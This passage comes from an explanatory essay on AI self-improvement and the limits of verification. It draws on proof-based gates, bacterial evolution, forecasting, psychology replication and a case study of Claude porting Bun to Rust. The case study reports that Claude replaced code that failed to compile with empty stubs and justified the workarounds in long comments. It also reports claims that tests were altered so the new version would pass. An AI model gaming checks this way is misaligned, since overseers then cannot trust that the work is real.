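For this simple score, every missed pair has an incumbent whose failure cannot be proved from the axioms. If p immediately outputs 0, the gate need not miss anything, because the record of q's run proves that q outputs 1. If the score instead requires correct answers on every input, the gate also misses some improvements over ordinary incumbents. For any program a, one can write a sorting program that first runs a on input 0 for as many steps as there are items in the list. If a has stopped by then, the sorting program outputs an empty list; otherwise it sorts the items correctly. It sorts every list correctly exactly when a never stops, and no proof system can prove this for every a that never stops.

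The gate in this example misses infinitely many programs, but this is no real loss. Whenever the strange sorting program is correct, it computes the same function as a plain sorting program, which does have a proof. Other cases are worse. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which a Gödel machine never finds any provable improvement.

A loop can also keep finding improvements even if its gate misses infinitely many of them. The gate for the series of prime-testing programs misses infinitely many, yet its loop never gets stuck.

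### Trusting the next version

A proof-based gate faces another difficulty if the machine can rewrite the gate. To approve a successor that will act on its own proofs, the machine would have to prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine cannot even affirm this about its own current reasoning. By Löb's theorem, if a proof system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

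One response is to restrict which parts of its code the machine can rewrite. The designers can choose one proof checker at the start, prevent the machine from changing it, and require every new version to pass its check. No version then has to show that a new proof system is reliable. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' model, a program can eventually rewrite any part of its own text, including the code that enforces its safety rules, so only something outside the program can protect a rule unconditionally.

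The LessWrong post *Safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers* describes a loop in which one proof covers every round. The proof shows that a compiler always preserves the behaviour of the program it translates. Because the compiler is itself a program, the proof also applies when it compiles itself, and by induction the result stays correct after any number of rounds. CakeML is a verified compiler that can compile itself. The proof guarantees only that the behaviour stays the same, so someone still has to measure whether the new version is faster. It also covers only the properties in the specification. An email server could provably return the right messages and still reveal something about another user's inbox through its response time.

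### Building from verified parts

A proposer can build candidates that have a proof from the start, rather than generating arbitrary programs and then trying to prove things about them. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI's outputs will always satisfy a given standard, but Melo and colleagues show how to build AIs whose outputs do. If we start with a few components that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it, every system we build has the property too. We can combine any number of components, so we can build infinitely many verified systems.

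Their main example is the property of always stopping. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so a network with finitely many layers always stops. If its input has L binary digits, we could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and check every output. This makes the question decidable, but in practice the check would never finish for an input of even a few hundred digits.

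Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method that works for any AI that always stops. A second program, the judge, checks each output before anyone receives it. If the judge rejects the output, the system replaces it with a default that the judge is known to accept. Every output of the combined system therefore passes the check, although the system may be slower and less useful. They concede that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want.

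An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), warns that a loop can remove the guarantee that a system will stop. Even if each call to a language model stops, an agent that keeps calling the model until it produces a certain output may run forever. A counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee.

This approach works for properties that survive when we combine components. Improvements often don't combine this way, since two changes that each raise the score alone may interfere when made together. But a self-improving system could use proofs to ensure that every candidate keeps some essential property, and tests to choose among them.

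## Improvement by variation and selection: evolution

Biological evolution improves organisms even though nothing in the process proves or predicts whether a change will help. This shows, on a large scale, that improvement doesn't require a general verifier.

### How selection works without prediction

Natural selection repeats four steps:

1. *Variation.* Copying errors, or mutations, make some offspring differ from their parents.
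2. *Trial.* Each organism lives or dies in whatever conditions it meets.
3. *Differential reproduction.* Organisms that suit those conditions leave more offspring on average.
4. *Inheritance.* The offspring carry their parents' genes, including any new mutations.

Suppose a flask contains 990 bacteria whose numbers double every hour and 10 mutants whose numbers triple. After ten hours, the mutants have grown from 1% of the population to 37%, and the average hourly growth factor has risen from 2.01 to 2.37. No single cell has improved, and nobody has examined any genes. The next useful mutation is now more likely to occur in one of the faster-growing cells, so improvements can build on each other.

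Mutations don't arise because an organism needs them. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) recounts how Luria and Delbrück showed this in 1943 with the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Mutations that made the bacteria resistant to a virus could occur before the bacteria were exposed to it, and the virus then killed the bacteria that lacked them.

In the self-improvement loop's terms, mutation is the proposer and the prevailing type of organism is the incumbent. Competition to reproduce is the gate, and the score is the number of descendants. The gate is noisy, because luck also affects which organisms reproduce, and local, because it compares only organisms living in the same place at the same time. It only ever tests a tiny fraction of the possible genomes. Chaitin (2010), in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, points out that there are 4 to the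 power of 3 billion possible sequences as long as the human genome, while life has existed for only about 4 billion years.

Selection also depends on what an organism does in a limited time, not on what it would eventually do, so the halting problem does not arise. A cell that has not divided by the time its rivals have eaten all the food has lost to them, even if it would have divided the next day.

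### The long-term experiment with *E. coli*

Lenski began an experiment in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli* that were identical except for a neutral genetic marker. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a flask of fresh medium and discard the rest. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. They don't exchange genes, so all new variation comes from mutation. Selection is very noisy, because a mutant cell that arises just before the transfer has a 1% chance of reaching the next flask, however good its mutation is.

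The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations, which they can later revive and compare with newer bacteria. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment had reached 82,000 generations when it resumed at Michigan State University in September 2025.

To measure fitness, the researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain whose colonies have a different colour, let them compete for food, and count the colonies of each colour before and after. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. After 50,000 generations, a typical population had a fitness about 70% higher than the ancestor's, so in a shared flask it would double about 17 times while the ancestor doubled 10 times.

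Progress was fast at first and then slowed, which could mean that the bacteria were approaching a limit. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two curves that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. Here *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations:

- Curve with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)
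- Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The first curve can never exceed 1.7007. The power law has no maximum, but its growth slows until each doubling of the number of generations adds only about 7% to fitness. If it continues to hold, the bacteria will reach twice the ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers.

Lenski and colleagues tested the curves with more than 1,100 new competitions, using the nine of the twelve populations for which the standard test still worked. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law a gain of 3.9%. The measured gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations improved. This is strong evidence against a ceiling at 1.7, but no finite experiment can rule out a much higher one. Lenski and colleagues conclude that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least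 for a long time".

Progress slowed partly because a useful mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already fitter. Faster mutation made only a modest difference. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, about a hundred times the original in the three that Lenski and colleagues tested. These three were fitter than the other six, but typically by only a few per cent. Several of the fast-mutating populations later evolved lower rates again, because most of the extra mutations that had any effect were harmful.

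The kind of mutation also matters. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, changed which types of mutation were most common in *E. coli*. Strains that produced even more of the type already most common in the ancestor had up to ten times fewer useful mutations, probably because evolution had already used up many of the useful ones of that type. A proposer can therefore become less productive by continuing to propose the same kinds of change.

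One population made a much larger change. The medium has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat it. This required a rearrangement of its DNA, and the bacteria needed other mutations to grow well on citrate. Billions of mutations had occurred in each population by generation 31,000, and the other eleven populations still lacked the ability at 80,000 generations.

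### What the fitness score measures

Selection favored bacteria for success against competitors rather than for the number of cells they produced, so a rise in fitness does not mean that the bacteria are better in every way. *The stagnation paradox* notes that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, partly because their cells are larger.

The definition of fitness affects comparisons between populations more than it affects the overall trend. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the competition data using fitness per generation and fitness per daily cycle. Both measures show the same long-term rise, but they rank the populations differently at almost every point in time.

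A series of wins can even make a population worse. Lenski describes a yeast experiment by Paquin and Adams in which each new type beat the one before it, yet fitness fell over the long run. This can happen when B beats A and C beats B, but A beats C, as in rock-paper-scissors. A gate that compares each candidate only with the incumbent cannot detect this. In the *E. coli* experiment, researchers can check for this by reviving frozen ancestors. Hundreds of competitions between samples from one population showed no significant effect of this kind.

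### Harmful mutations and the error threshold

Biologists can see what mutation does with almost no selection by choosing parents regardless of fitness. Sane and colleagues, for example, started each new colony from the existing colony closest to a spot they had marked in advance. *Experimental Evolution in Tetrahymena* reports that fitness usually falls in experiments of this kind, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful.

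The share of genetic changes that do harm varies with the organism and the type of change. In one virus that infects bacteria, 20% of single-letter mutations were lethal, according to *Horizontal gene transfer dynamics and distribution of fitness effects*. *Experimental determination of evolutionary barriers to horizontal gene transfer* reports that of 44 genes put into *E. coli* from another bacterium, 36 did harm, 5 had no clear effect and 3 helped. Useful mutations seem more common in the plant *Arabidopsis*, where *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations* found more of them than earlier literature had predicted.

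Selection can make progress even if most mutations are harmful, but only if enough offspring escape them. In 1971 Eigen described an error threshold, a mutation rate above which a population loses its fittest genetic sequence even though that sequence still reproduces fastest. Suppose the fittest sequence has L letters and makes σ copies for every copy that any other sequence makes. If each letter has a probability u of being miscopied, a whole copy is free of errors with probability (1 − u)ᴸ. If we ignore the rare mutations that restore the fittest sequence, it survives in the long run only if

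σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1, or roughly uL < ln σ when u is small.

With σ = 2 and a genome of 1,000 letters, the threshold is about one error per 1,400 letters copied. With a genome of 10,000 letters, copying must be ten times as accurate. The threshold therefore limits how much information a genome can hold at a given mutation rate.

A larger population doesn't solve the problem. Wilke, in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, explains that an error threshold can exist even in an infinite population, and that whether it exists, and where, depends on how fitness varies between sequences. Crossing this threshold is different from extinction. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) defines the error threshold by the loss of the favoured type, and the extinction threshold by the loss of the whole population through lethal mutations.

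In this model the gate always favours the best sequence, and the failure comes from unreliable copying. Computers can copy a program exactly, so a loop that keeps its current best program until it finds a better one won't lose that program to copying errors. But a proposer that makes many random changes at once has a similar problem. If each of 100 independent changes has a 5% chance of breaking a program, only about 0.6% of candidates will still work.

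### What selection can learn in a feasible time

The *E. coli* experiment does not tell us which abilities selection could find before the sun burns out. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, proposes a mathematical way to answer this. An organism must respond to n conditions, each of which is on or off, such as whether a cell is making a certain protein. An ideal function f gives the best response to each combination x, either +1 or −1. The organism's genes encode another function, r, and its true score is

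Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x),

where D(x) is the probability of meeting combination x. The score is 1 if r always gives the best response, 0 if it does so half the time and −1 if it never does. Selection has access only to a bounded score, which is the average over a finite sample of experiences.

In each generation, the model does the following:

1. Mutation generates a limited number of variants of r, and r itself remains a candidate.
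2. Each candidate receives a score from a sample of experiences.
3. If any candidates beat r by at least a fixed margin, one of them replaces it at random.
4. Otherwise, a random candidate replaces r if its score is no more than that margin below r's.

Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if this process can, from any starting point, come as close as we like to a perfect score with high probability and feasible resources. Feasible means that the numbers of variants, experiences and generations grow no faster than a polynomial, such as n², in the number of conditions, n, and the required accuracy. With 100 conditions, n² is 10,000, while the number of possible combinations, 2ⁿ, is about 10³⁰.

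Valiant proves that when all combinations are equally likely, selection can find any rule of the form "respond if all of these conditions are on". Under the same assumption, it cannot find every parity rule, which has the form "respond if an odd number of these conditions are on". The table shows the true score of four successive guesses. In each column, the guess has the same form as the ideal rule, which uses conditions 1 and 4.

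| Conditions in the guess | Score if the rule is "all on" | Score if the rule is "odd number on" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1, 4 | 1 | 1 |

Each step in the table raises the score for the "all on" rule, so selection can follow those steps. But for the parity rule, every wrong guess is right exactly half the time, so a nearly correct guess scores no better than any other wrong guess. Valiant's proof shows that no other way of encoding the guesses and generating variants would let selection find the parity rule.

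A learner that sees individual examples can find parity rules easily. In Lu's example, the teacher's secret rule about three binary digits was a parity rule, and the learner needed only three questions to find it. Selection fails because it receives a total score instead of separate answers. Rice's theorem plays no part in this failure, since every function in the model is quick to compute and every bounded score is a finite average.

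Valiant suggests that evolution can build complex mechanisms in stages. Once selection has produced some simple functions, their outputs can serve as inputs to the next stage. The result can be arbitrarily complex, provided that each stage is useful by itself. This may explain how evolution produces such complex mechanisms with such a limited method, though Valiant's theorems don't show that suitable stages exist for any particular organ.

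### Evolving programs and the halting problem

Chaitin's model allows much faster progress than any ordinary computer could achieve. The organisms are programs that output a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is also a program, which takes the text of an organism and outputs a new organism. Mutations occur at random, and an n-bit mutation has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The new organism replaces the old one if it outputs a larger number.

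Chaitin measures progress with the Busy Beaver function, BB(N), the largest number that any program of at most N bits can output. This function grows faster than any computable function. Reaching BB(N) takes about 2ᴺ mutations if each attempt starts from scratch, about N if Chaitin chooses the mutations by hand, and roughly N² if the mutations are random but build on earlier successes.

The proof uses a number called Ω, which is the probability that a program made of random bits eventually stops. Anyone who knew its first N binary digits could solve the halting problem for every program of up to N bits. Each organism in the proof contains an estimate of Ω that is slightly too low. It runs all programs in parallel until the total probability of those that have stopped reaches the estimate, then outputs a number that records how far it ran them. With a better estimate, it runs them for longer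 and outputs a larger number.

A mutation called Mₖ raises the estimate by 2⁻ᵏ, with one of two results:

- If the new estimate is still below Ω, the organism eventually stops with a larger number, and the gate should accept it.
- If the new estimate is above Ω, the organism waits for ever for programs that never stop, and the gate should reject it.

Trying M₁, M₂, M₃, … in order adds a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on whenever the result stays below Ω. Each step determines roughly one more digit of Ω. A random process takes a little more than k attempts, up to a constant factor, to produce Mₖ. The first N digits therefore take about 1 + 2 + … + N attempts, which grows roughly as N².

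Selection runs into a limit of computability, because no algorithm can always tell an organism that will never stop from one that is merely slow. Chaitin assumes that selection can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question about halting. The digits of Ω come from the oracle's answers, not from the mutations. Chaitin also uses the oracle to remove mutations that never finish writing a new organism, and concedes that a proof that exploits this second use is "questionable".

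An ordinary computer could not match this speed. Suppose a random loop without an oracle, whose steps always finish, reached BB(N) within N² mutations at least half the time. A program could then run the loop for N² mutations on every possible sequence of coin tosses and find the largest number it produced. This would give a computable function at least as large as BB(N) for every N, which is impossible.

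But endless progress doesn't require the oracle. Another of Chaitin's mutations always raises an organism's output by exactly one. A gate that accepts only this mutation would let fitness rise for ever, just as the gate for the prime-testing programs does. The oracle makes the progress uncomputably fast. *Relativizing an incompressible number and an incompressible function* (2016) also removes the need for the oracle, in a modified version of Chaitin's construction, by limiting how long programs may run. Real organisms have no oracle, so Chaitin's N² result doesn't show that biological evolution can do more than computation can.

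### Objections to the comparison with evolution

Valiant's version of selection provably improves, and an ordinary computer can run it. So even if a theorem about algorithms wouldn't restrict evolution, because evolution is a physical process, selection doesn't need any power that programs lack.

Evolution is slow and wasteful. The *E. coli* experiment has discarded 99% of its cells every day for decades, and its bacteria needed 50,000 generations to become 70% fitter. These are objections to evolution's speed and efficiency. A system that made better guesses, tested them faster or stored its best versions could use far fewer trials. But if each trial took months of computing, an AI might get little benefit from a method that needs billions of them.

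The objection that evolution moves only in small steps is partly about whether improvement can continue, since small steps can leave a population stuck at a local maximum. Lenski and colleagues found that one population had the lowest fitness and the smallest later gains, apparently because earlier mutations had left it with fewer ways to improve. But that population was still improving, and an engineer can replace an entire component at once.

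A more serious difference is that in evolution the environment determines which changes are improvements. Bacteria don't have to work out which mutations help them use glucose, because cells with those mutations leave more descendants in the flask. An AI will likewise need weather data to improve its weather forecasts, however cleverly it rewrites itself. This limits what a system can learn in isolation, but it doesn't make self-improvement impossible. An AI can run experiments or receive data from outside, and for some tasks, such as testing whether numbers are prime, it can check its answers by calculation. The environment doesn't have to keep changing either, since the *E. coli* populations continued to improve under almost constant conditions.

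A bacterium can't inspect its own mutations and decide which to keep, so evolution doesn't show that an AI could safely control the test that decides which of its changes to keep. A bacterium also can't change the rule that researchers transfer 1% of the flask each day, whereas an AI with access to its own tests might make them easier to pass. This difference affects how reliable self-improvement would be, but the argument from Rice's theorem concerns any algorithm that judges programs, whether it sits inside the system or outside it, so if improvement required a general verifier, moving the test outside wouldn't help.

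## Improvement by testing and correction: science and software engineering

Unlike bacteria, which can't examine a mutation before trying it, scientists and engineers can study a new theory or program in advance. When it fails, they can often find out why and design the next one to fix the fault. They still have no general verifier, so they accept new theories and programs on limited evidence and later have to withdraw some of them.

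### Weather forecasting

A weather forecasting centre estimates the current state of the atmosphere from observations. A computer then applies the equations of physics to work out what happens next, one short time step at a time. Each step involves calculations for about half a billion points, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015).

Meteorologists can score Tuesday's forecast on Tuesday. One standard score compares the predicted pressure pattern about 5 km above the ground with the pattern later estimated from observations. Meteorologists first subtract the long-term average, so a forecast gets no credit for predicting that winter will be cold. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and anything above 60% is useful. Bauer and colleagues found that, by this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day per decade,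 so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), one-week forecasts had become about as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980.

Meteorologists could compare a new model with the old one on the same past days and keep the one with better scores, although nobody ever proved that a new model would beat the old one on every future day. Bauer and colleagues think forecasting has an advantage over many other sciences here, because daily scores from the whole globe let meteorologists test proposed changes properly.

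A bad forecast can also guide the next proposed change, whereas a failed mutation in Lenski's bacteria does not guide the next mutation. The six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 was badly wrong over Europe because it put a large atmospheric wave in the wrong place. Meteorologists traced the wave back to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to what had happened, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

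More recently, some forecasters have replaced the equations with neural networks. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained a network called GraphCast on 39 years of weather data. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, altitude and time ahead. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, reported a successor, GenCast, that produces a range of possible forecasts. It beat the leading physics-based system of that kind on 97% of 1,320 combinations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own machine-learning model in daily service in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model.

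GraphCast's remaining 10% shows that "better" in science usually means better on the whole, with exceptions. Its score also had a flaw, because it penalized a misplaced storm twice, once for the storm the forecast missed and once for the storm it wrongly predicted. A network trained on such a score learns to blur storms when their location is uncertain. The blurred map scores well, but it looks less like real weather and is less useful to someone who wants to know how strong the storm will be.

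### What a poor gate costs

Psychology journals typically applied a much weaker test, accepting a finding if it was "statistically significant", which means that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies. Of the originals, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the average effect in the repeats was about half as large.

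Chance false positives are part of the explanation. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their experiments detect half of the true ones. They will get 50 correct positive results and about 45 false ones, because 5% of the 900 false hypotheses will pass by chance. If journals publish only positive results, nearly half of the published findings will be wrong, even though every researcher followed the rules.

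Many researchers also applied the rules loosely, often without realising it. A researcher who can choose among several outcomes, drop a condition or add participants after looking at the data gets several chances to pass the test. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, calculated that four such choices together raise the rate of false positives from 5% to 61%.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. It may have missed a real effect by chance, or its participants may have differed in some way that mattered. Still, psychology's checks had clearly let through many claims that they should have stopped, and psychologists had spent years building on some of them.

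Scientists discovered flaws in how journals select studies by running more experiments, and some then changed the selection process. Under one reform, a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found in *An Excess of Positive Results* that 44% of the first hypotheses in such studies were supported, against 96% in ordinary papers. One would expect a lower rate if the old process had been hiding failures.

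### Being right without knowing it

In 1965, Gold's *Limiting Recursion* and Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* independently described a weaker standard than decidability that suits this kind of inquiry. Their procedure keeps running and outputs a current guess, which it may change. It decides a question *in the limit* if, for every input, it changes its guess only finitely many times and the last guess is correct. The procedure need not indicate which guess is the last.

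The halting problem is decidable if a procedure may revise its answer a finite number of times. The procedure starts with the answer that the program will never stop, runs the program, and changes the answer if it stops. The answer changes at most once, and the final answer is always right. But if the program never stops, the first answer is right and running the procedure will never confirm it.

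The same method can compare two versions of a system, an incumbent and a candidate. Let the true score be the number of tasks, out of three, that a program eventually solves, with no time limit. Rice's theorem rules out a general verifier for this score. Suppose the incumbent solves one task after 10 steps, another after 50,000, and never solves the third. The candidate solves the three tasks after 2,000, 3,000 and 1,000,000 steps. The procedure runs both programs on all three tasks and always guesses that whichever has solved more so far is better. If they are tied, it chooses the incumbent.

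| Steps so far | Incumbent's score | Candidate's score | Is the candidate better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 5,000 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 2,000,000 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

The last guess is correct and never changes. The guess can change only when one of the scores rises, and the two scores can rise at most six times in total, so the guess changes at most six times for any two programs. Someone who checked the guess after 100,000 steps would still have got the wrong answer.

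Someone watching after two million steps would have the right answer but couldn't be certain of it, because the incumbent is still running on the third task and, for all they can tell, might finish and tie. We know it won't finish only because we assumed so in the example.

Gold and Putnam showed that this standard covers exactly the questions that an ordinary program could answer if it could also consult an oracle for the halting problem. These include whether a program stops on a given input, and whether a program that always stops gives the right answer on every input. For the second question, a procedure can guess "yes", test one input after another, and change to "no" at the first mistake. Some harder questions are undecidable even in the limit, such as whether an arbitrary program stops on every input, or whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function.

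A scientist testing a general law is in a similar position to someone waiting for a program to stop, because one counterexample refutes the law but no number of successes finally establishes it. A guarantee that guesses will eventually settle on the right answer is only modest comfort, since a procedure could be wrong for a billion years and still meet it. Weather forecasters need more than this, and they have a record of how often their recent forecasts were right.

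### Proving facts about one program

Software engineers face Rice's theorem directly, since "has no bugs" is the sort of property it covers. One way round it is to prove something about a single program. CSER remarks that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Engineers who want a proof deliberately design the program to make one possible.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do what a mathematical specification requires. The proof runs to about 200,000 lines, and a computer checked every step. Testing had found 16 bugs in the code, and they found another 144 while working on the proof. The proof assumes that the hardware works and that the compiler translates the C code correctly.

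CompCert, a verified compiler for C, removes much of the doubt about whether a compiler translates programs correctly, although its proof covers only the main stages of translation. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled them with different compilers and looked for disagreements, and they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. They found a few bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not then cover, but after about six years of processor time they had found no wrong translations in the verified stages.

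Both proofs took a lot of work. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, for a program that a good team can write in two or three. A self-improving system that required this standard of proof for every change, as a Gödel machine does, would need proofs to take far less work.

### Rejecting some good programs

A second approach uses a check that is sound but not complete. Many programming languages have a type system, a set of rules about which kinds of data each operation may use, and the compiler rejects any program that breaks them. It will reject a program that adds a number to a word even if that line can never run, because it doesn't try to work out which lines run. The check rejects a few harmless programs as a result, but it always finishes.

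Astrée, an analyser for C programs, works with ranges instead of exact values. If x lies between 0 and 10 and the program divides by x + 1, the divisor lies between 1 and 11, so Astrée can rule out a division by zero without running the program. Now suppose the program sets y to x − x and divides by y + 1. The divisor is always 1, but an analyser that tracked only ranges would calculate that y lies between −10 and 10 and warn about a division by zero that can't happen.

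Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (*The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, 2005) reduced such false alarms by adding more precise methods for the kinds of calculation in control software. On the flight-control software of the Airbus A340, some 132,000 lines of C, they reduced the number to zero, which amounts to a proof that none of the errors Astrée checks for can occur. This worked because flight-control software is unusually regular. A different program could still produce thousands of false alarms.

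These methods can establish that a new version lacks certain faults, but usually not that people will find it more useful than the old one.

### Trying changes on users

Companies run experiments to test changes to their websites. They show the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another, and compare what the two groups do. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, report that about a third of the changes tested at Microsoft helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where earlier experiments had already found many of the easy gains, only 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results.

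A system can improve steadily even if most of its proposed changes don't help, as long as it has a good test for deciding which to keep. Suppose that of 100 proposed changes, 15 raise a score by 1% each, 35 lower it by 1% each and 50 do nothing. A company that adopted all 100 would lower its score by about 18%, while one that kept only the 15 good ones would raise it by about 16%. Real tests are sometimes wrong, and a company that runs thousands of them needs to allow for how many changes will pass by luck.

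Engineers also limit the damage from those mistakes by releasing a new version to a few users first and going back to the old one if they find problems. Accepting a version is then a guess they can revise, much as in Gold and Putnam's procedures, so they can tolerate more errors from the gate.

### An AI rewrites Bun

All of these methods except full proof were used in 2026, when Anthropic's AI, Claude, translated a large program called Bun from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, and millions of people use it indirectly. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the Zig version had 535,496 lines and kept having bugs in which it used memory it had already released or failed to release memory at all. Rust's compiler rejects most code of that kind. Sumner estimates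 that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate Bun by hand. Claude did it in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices.

The new program was meant to behave like the old one, apart from the bugs. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so Sumner needed other grounds for accepting the new program.

He began with about three hours of discussion with Claude, which produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. During the full run, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

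The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner asked Claude to get everything to compile, it began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

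The next step was to run Bun's own tests, which are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one platform they make about 1.39 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 early on to 23 two days later. Sumner merged the translation into the main copy of the code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

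Two companies used the merged version before its first stable release on 20 August (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). Anthropic switched Claude Code, its programming tool, to the new version in June. Willison (2026) checked this independently by searching the installed program for traces of Rust, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. Prisma, which runs its customers' programs on Bun, adopted a preview version after testing it against failures it had seen in the old one.

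### What went wrong afterwards

By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one. The team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different. In Zig, an action inside an assertion, a line that checks whether some condition holds, always runs. Claude translated an assertion containing a necessary action into a Rust assertion that the compiler removes from the version users receive. This removed the action too, and broke live reloading of some web pages in that version but not in the one developers use for debugging.

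Another bug came from a temporary value that Claude had left in the code. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

More faults turned up after the stable release. On 4 September, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed 202 fixed issues, 15 of which were regressions from version 1.4.0. It's unclear how many of those came from the translation, because 1.4.0 had many other changes. A day later, *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) fixed two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced, one of which stopped some programs from loading. The developers added a test for that one, so the test suite improved along with the program. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported fixes for another 166 issues by 10 October.

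However, the new version fixed 128 bugs that Sumner could reproduce in the last Zig release. After packaging the same project 2,000 times in one run, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. The new version was also 2% to 5% faster on his benchmarks. This looks like a clear improvement overall, though the figures come from a developer judging his own project, and careful work in Zig might have achieved some of the same gains.

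### Was the evidence good enough?

Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, doubts in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that tests that had missed so many bugs in Bun's Zig code should be trusted to catch bugs in a million new lines that no human had fully reviewed.

The tests could show that the new version did the same as the old one in about 60,000 cases, which is most of what one wants from a translation, but not that either version was free of bugs. Programmers had also written those tests with the old code's mistakes in mind, and a new language brings new mistakes, such as the vanished assertion. The tests were therefore weakest where the translation was most likely to go wrong, and the staged release was needed to find what they missed.

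Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a further complaint, that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement that nobody skipped or deleted tests doesn't quite answer this. Some changes could be legitimate, however, because tests that require identical behaviour will reject some improvements. One test expected Bun to stop with an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

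The case also partly supports the weak version of LaForge's argument, that testing makes self-improvement slow. Claude took 11 days to produce a version that passed the tests, and the stable release came 14 weeks after that. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the missed release dates, starting with 7 July. The developers were also adding features, so checking did not cause all of the delay.

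The conditions for Bun's Rust rewrite were favourable. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs an extremely thorough set of tests and an engineer who knows the code very well. A translator can also use the old program as a working model of the right behaviour, while someone designing a better AI has no such model to copy.

The port is still a small example of self-improvement. Claude Code runs on Bun, so Claude was rewriting part of the software it works through, and Claude Code then started 10% faster on Linux. The underlying model did not change, and a person chose the goal and supervised the process.

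### Do people supply something no program can?

A defender of the strong version could say that all these examples involve people. Perhaps science and engineering improve because people have a kind of insight that is not subject to the limits on algorithms, and an AI on its own would lack it.

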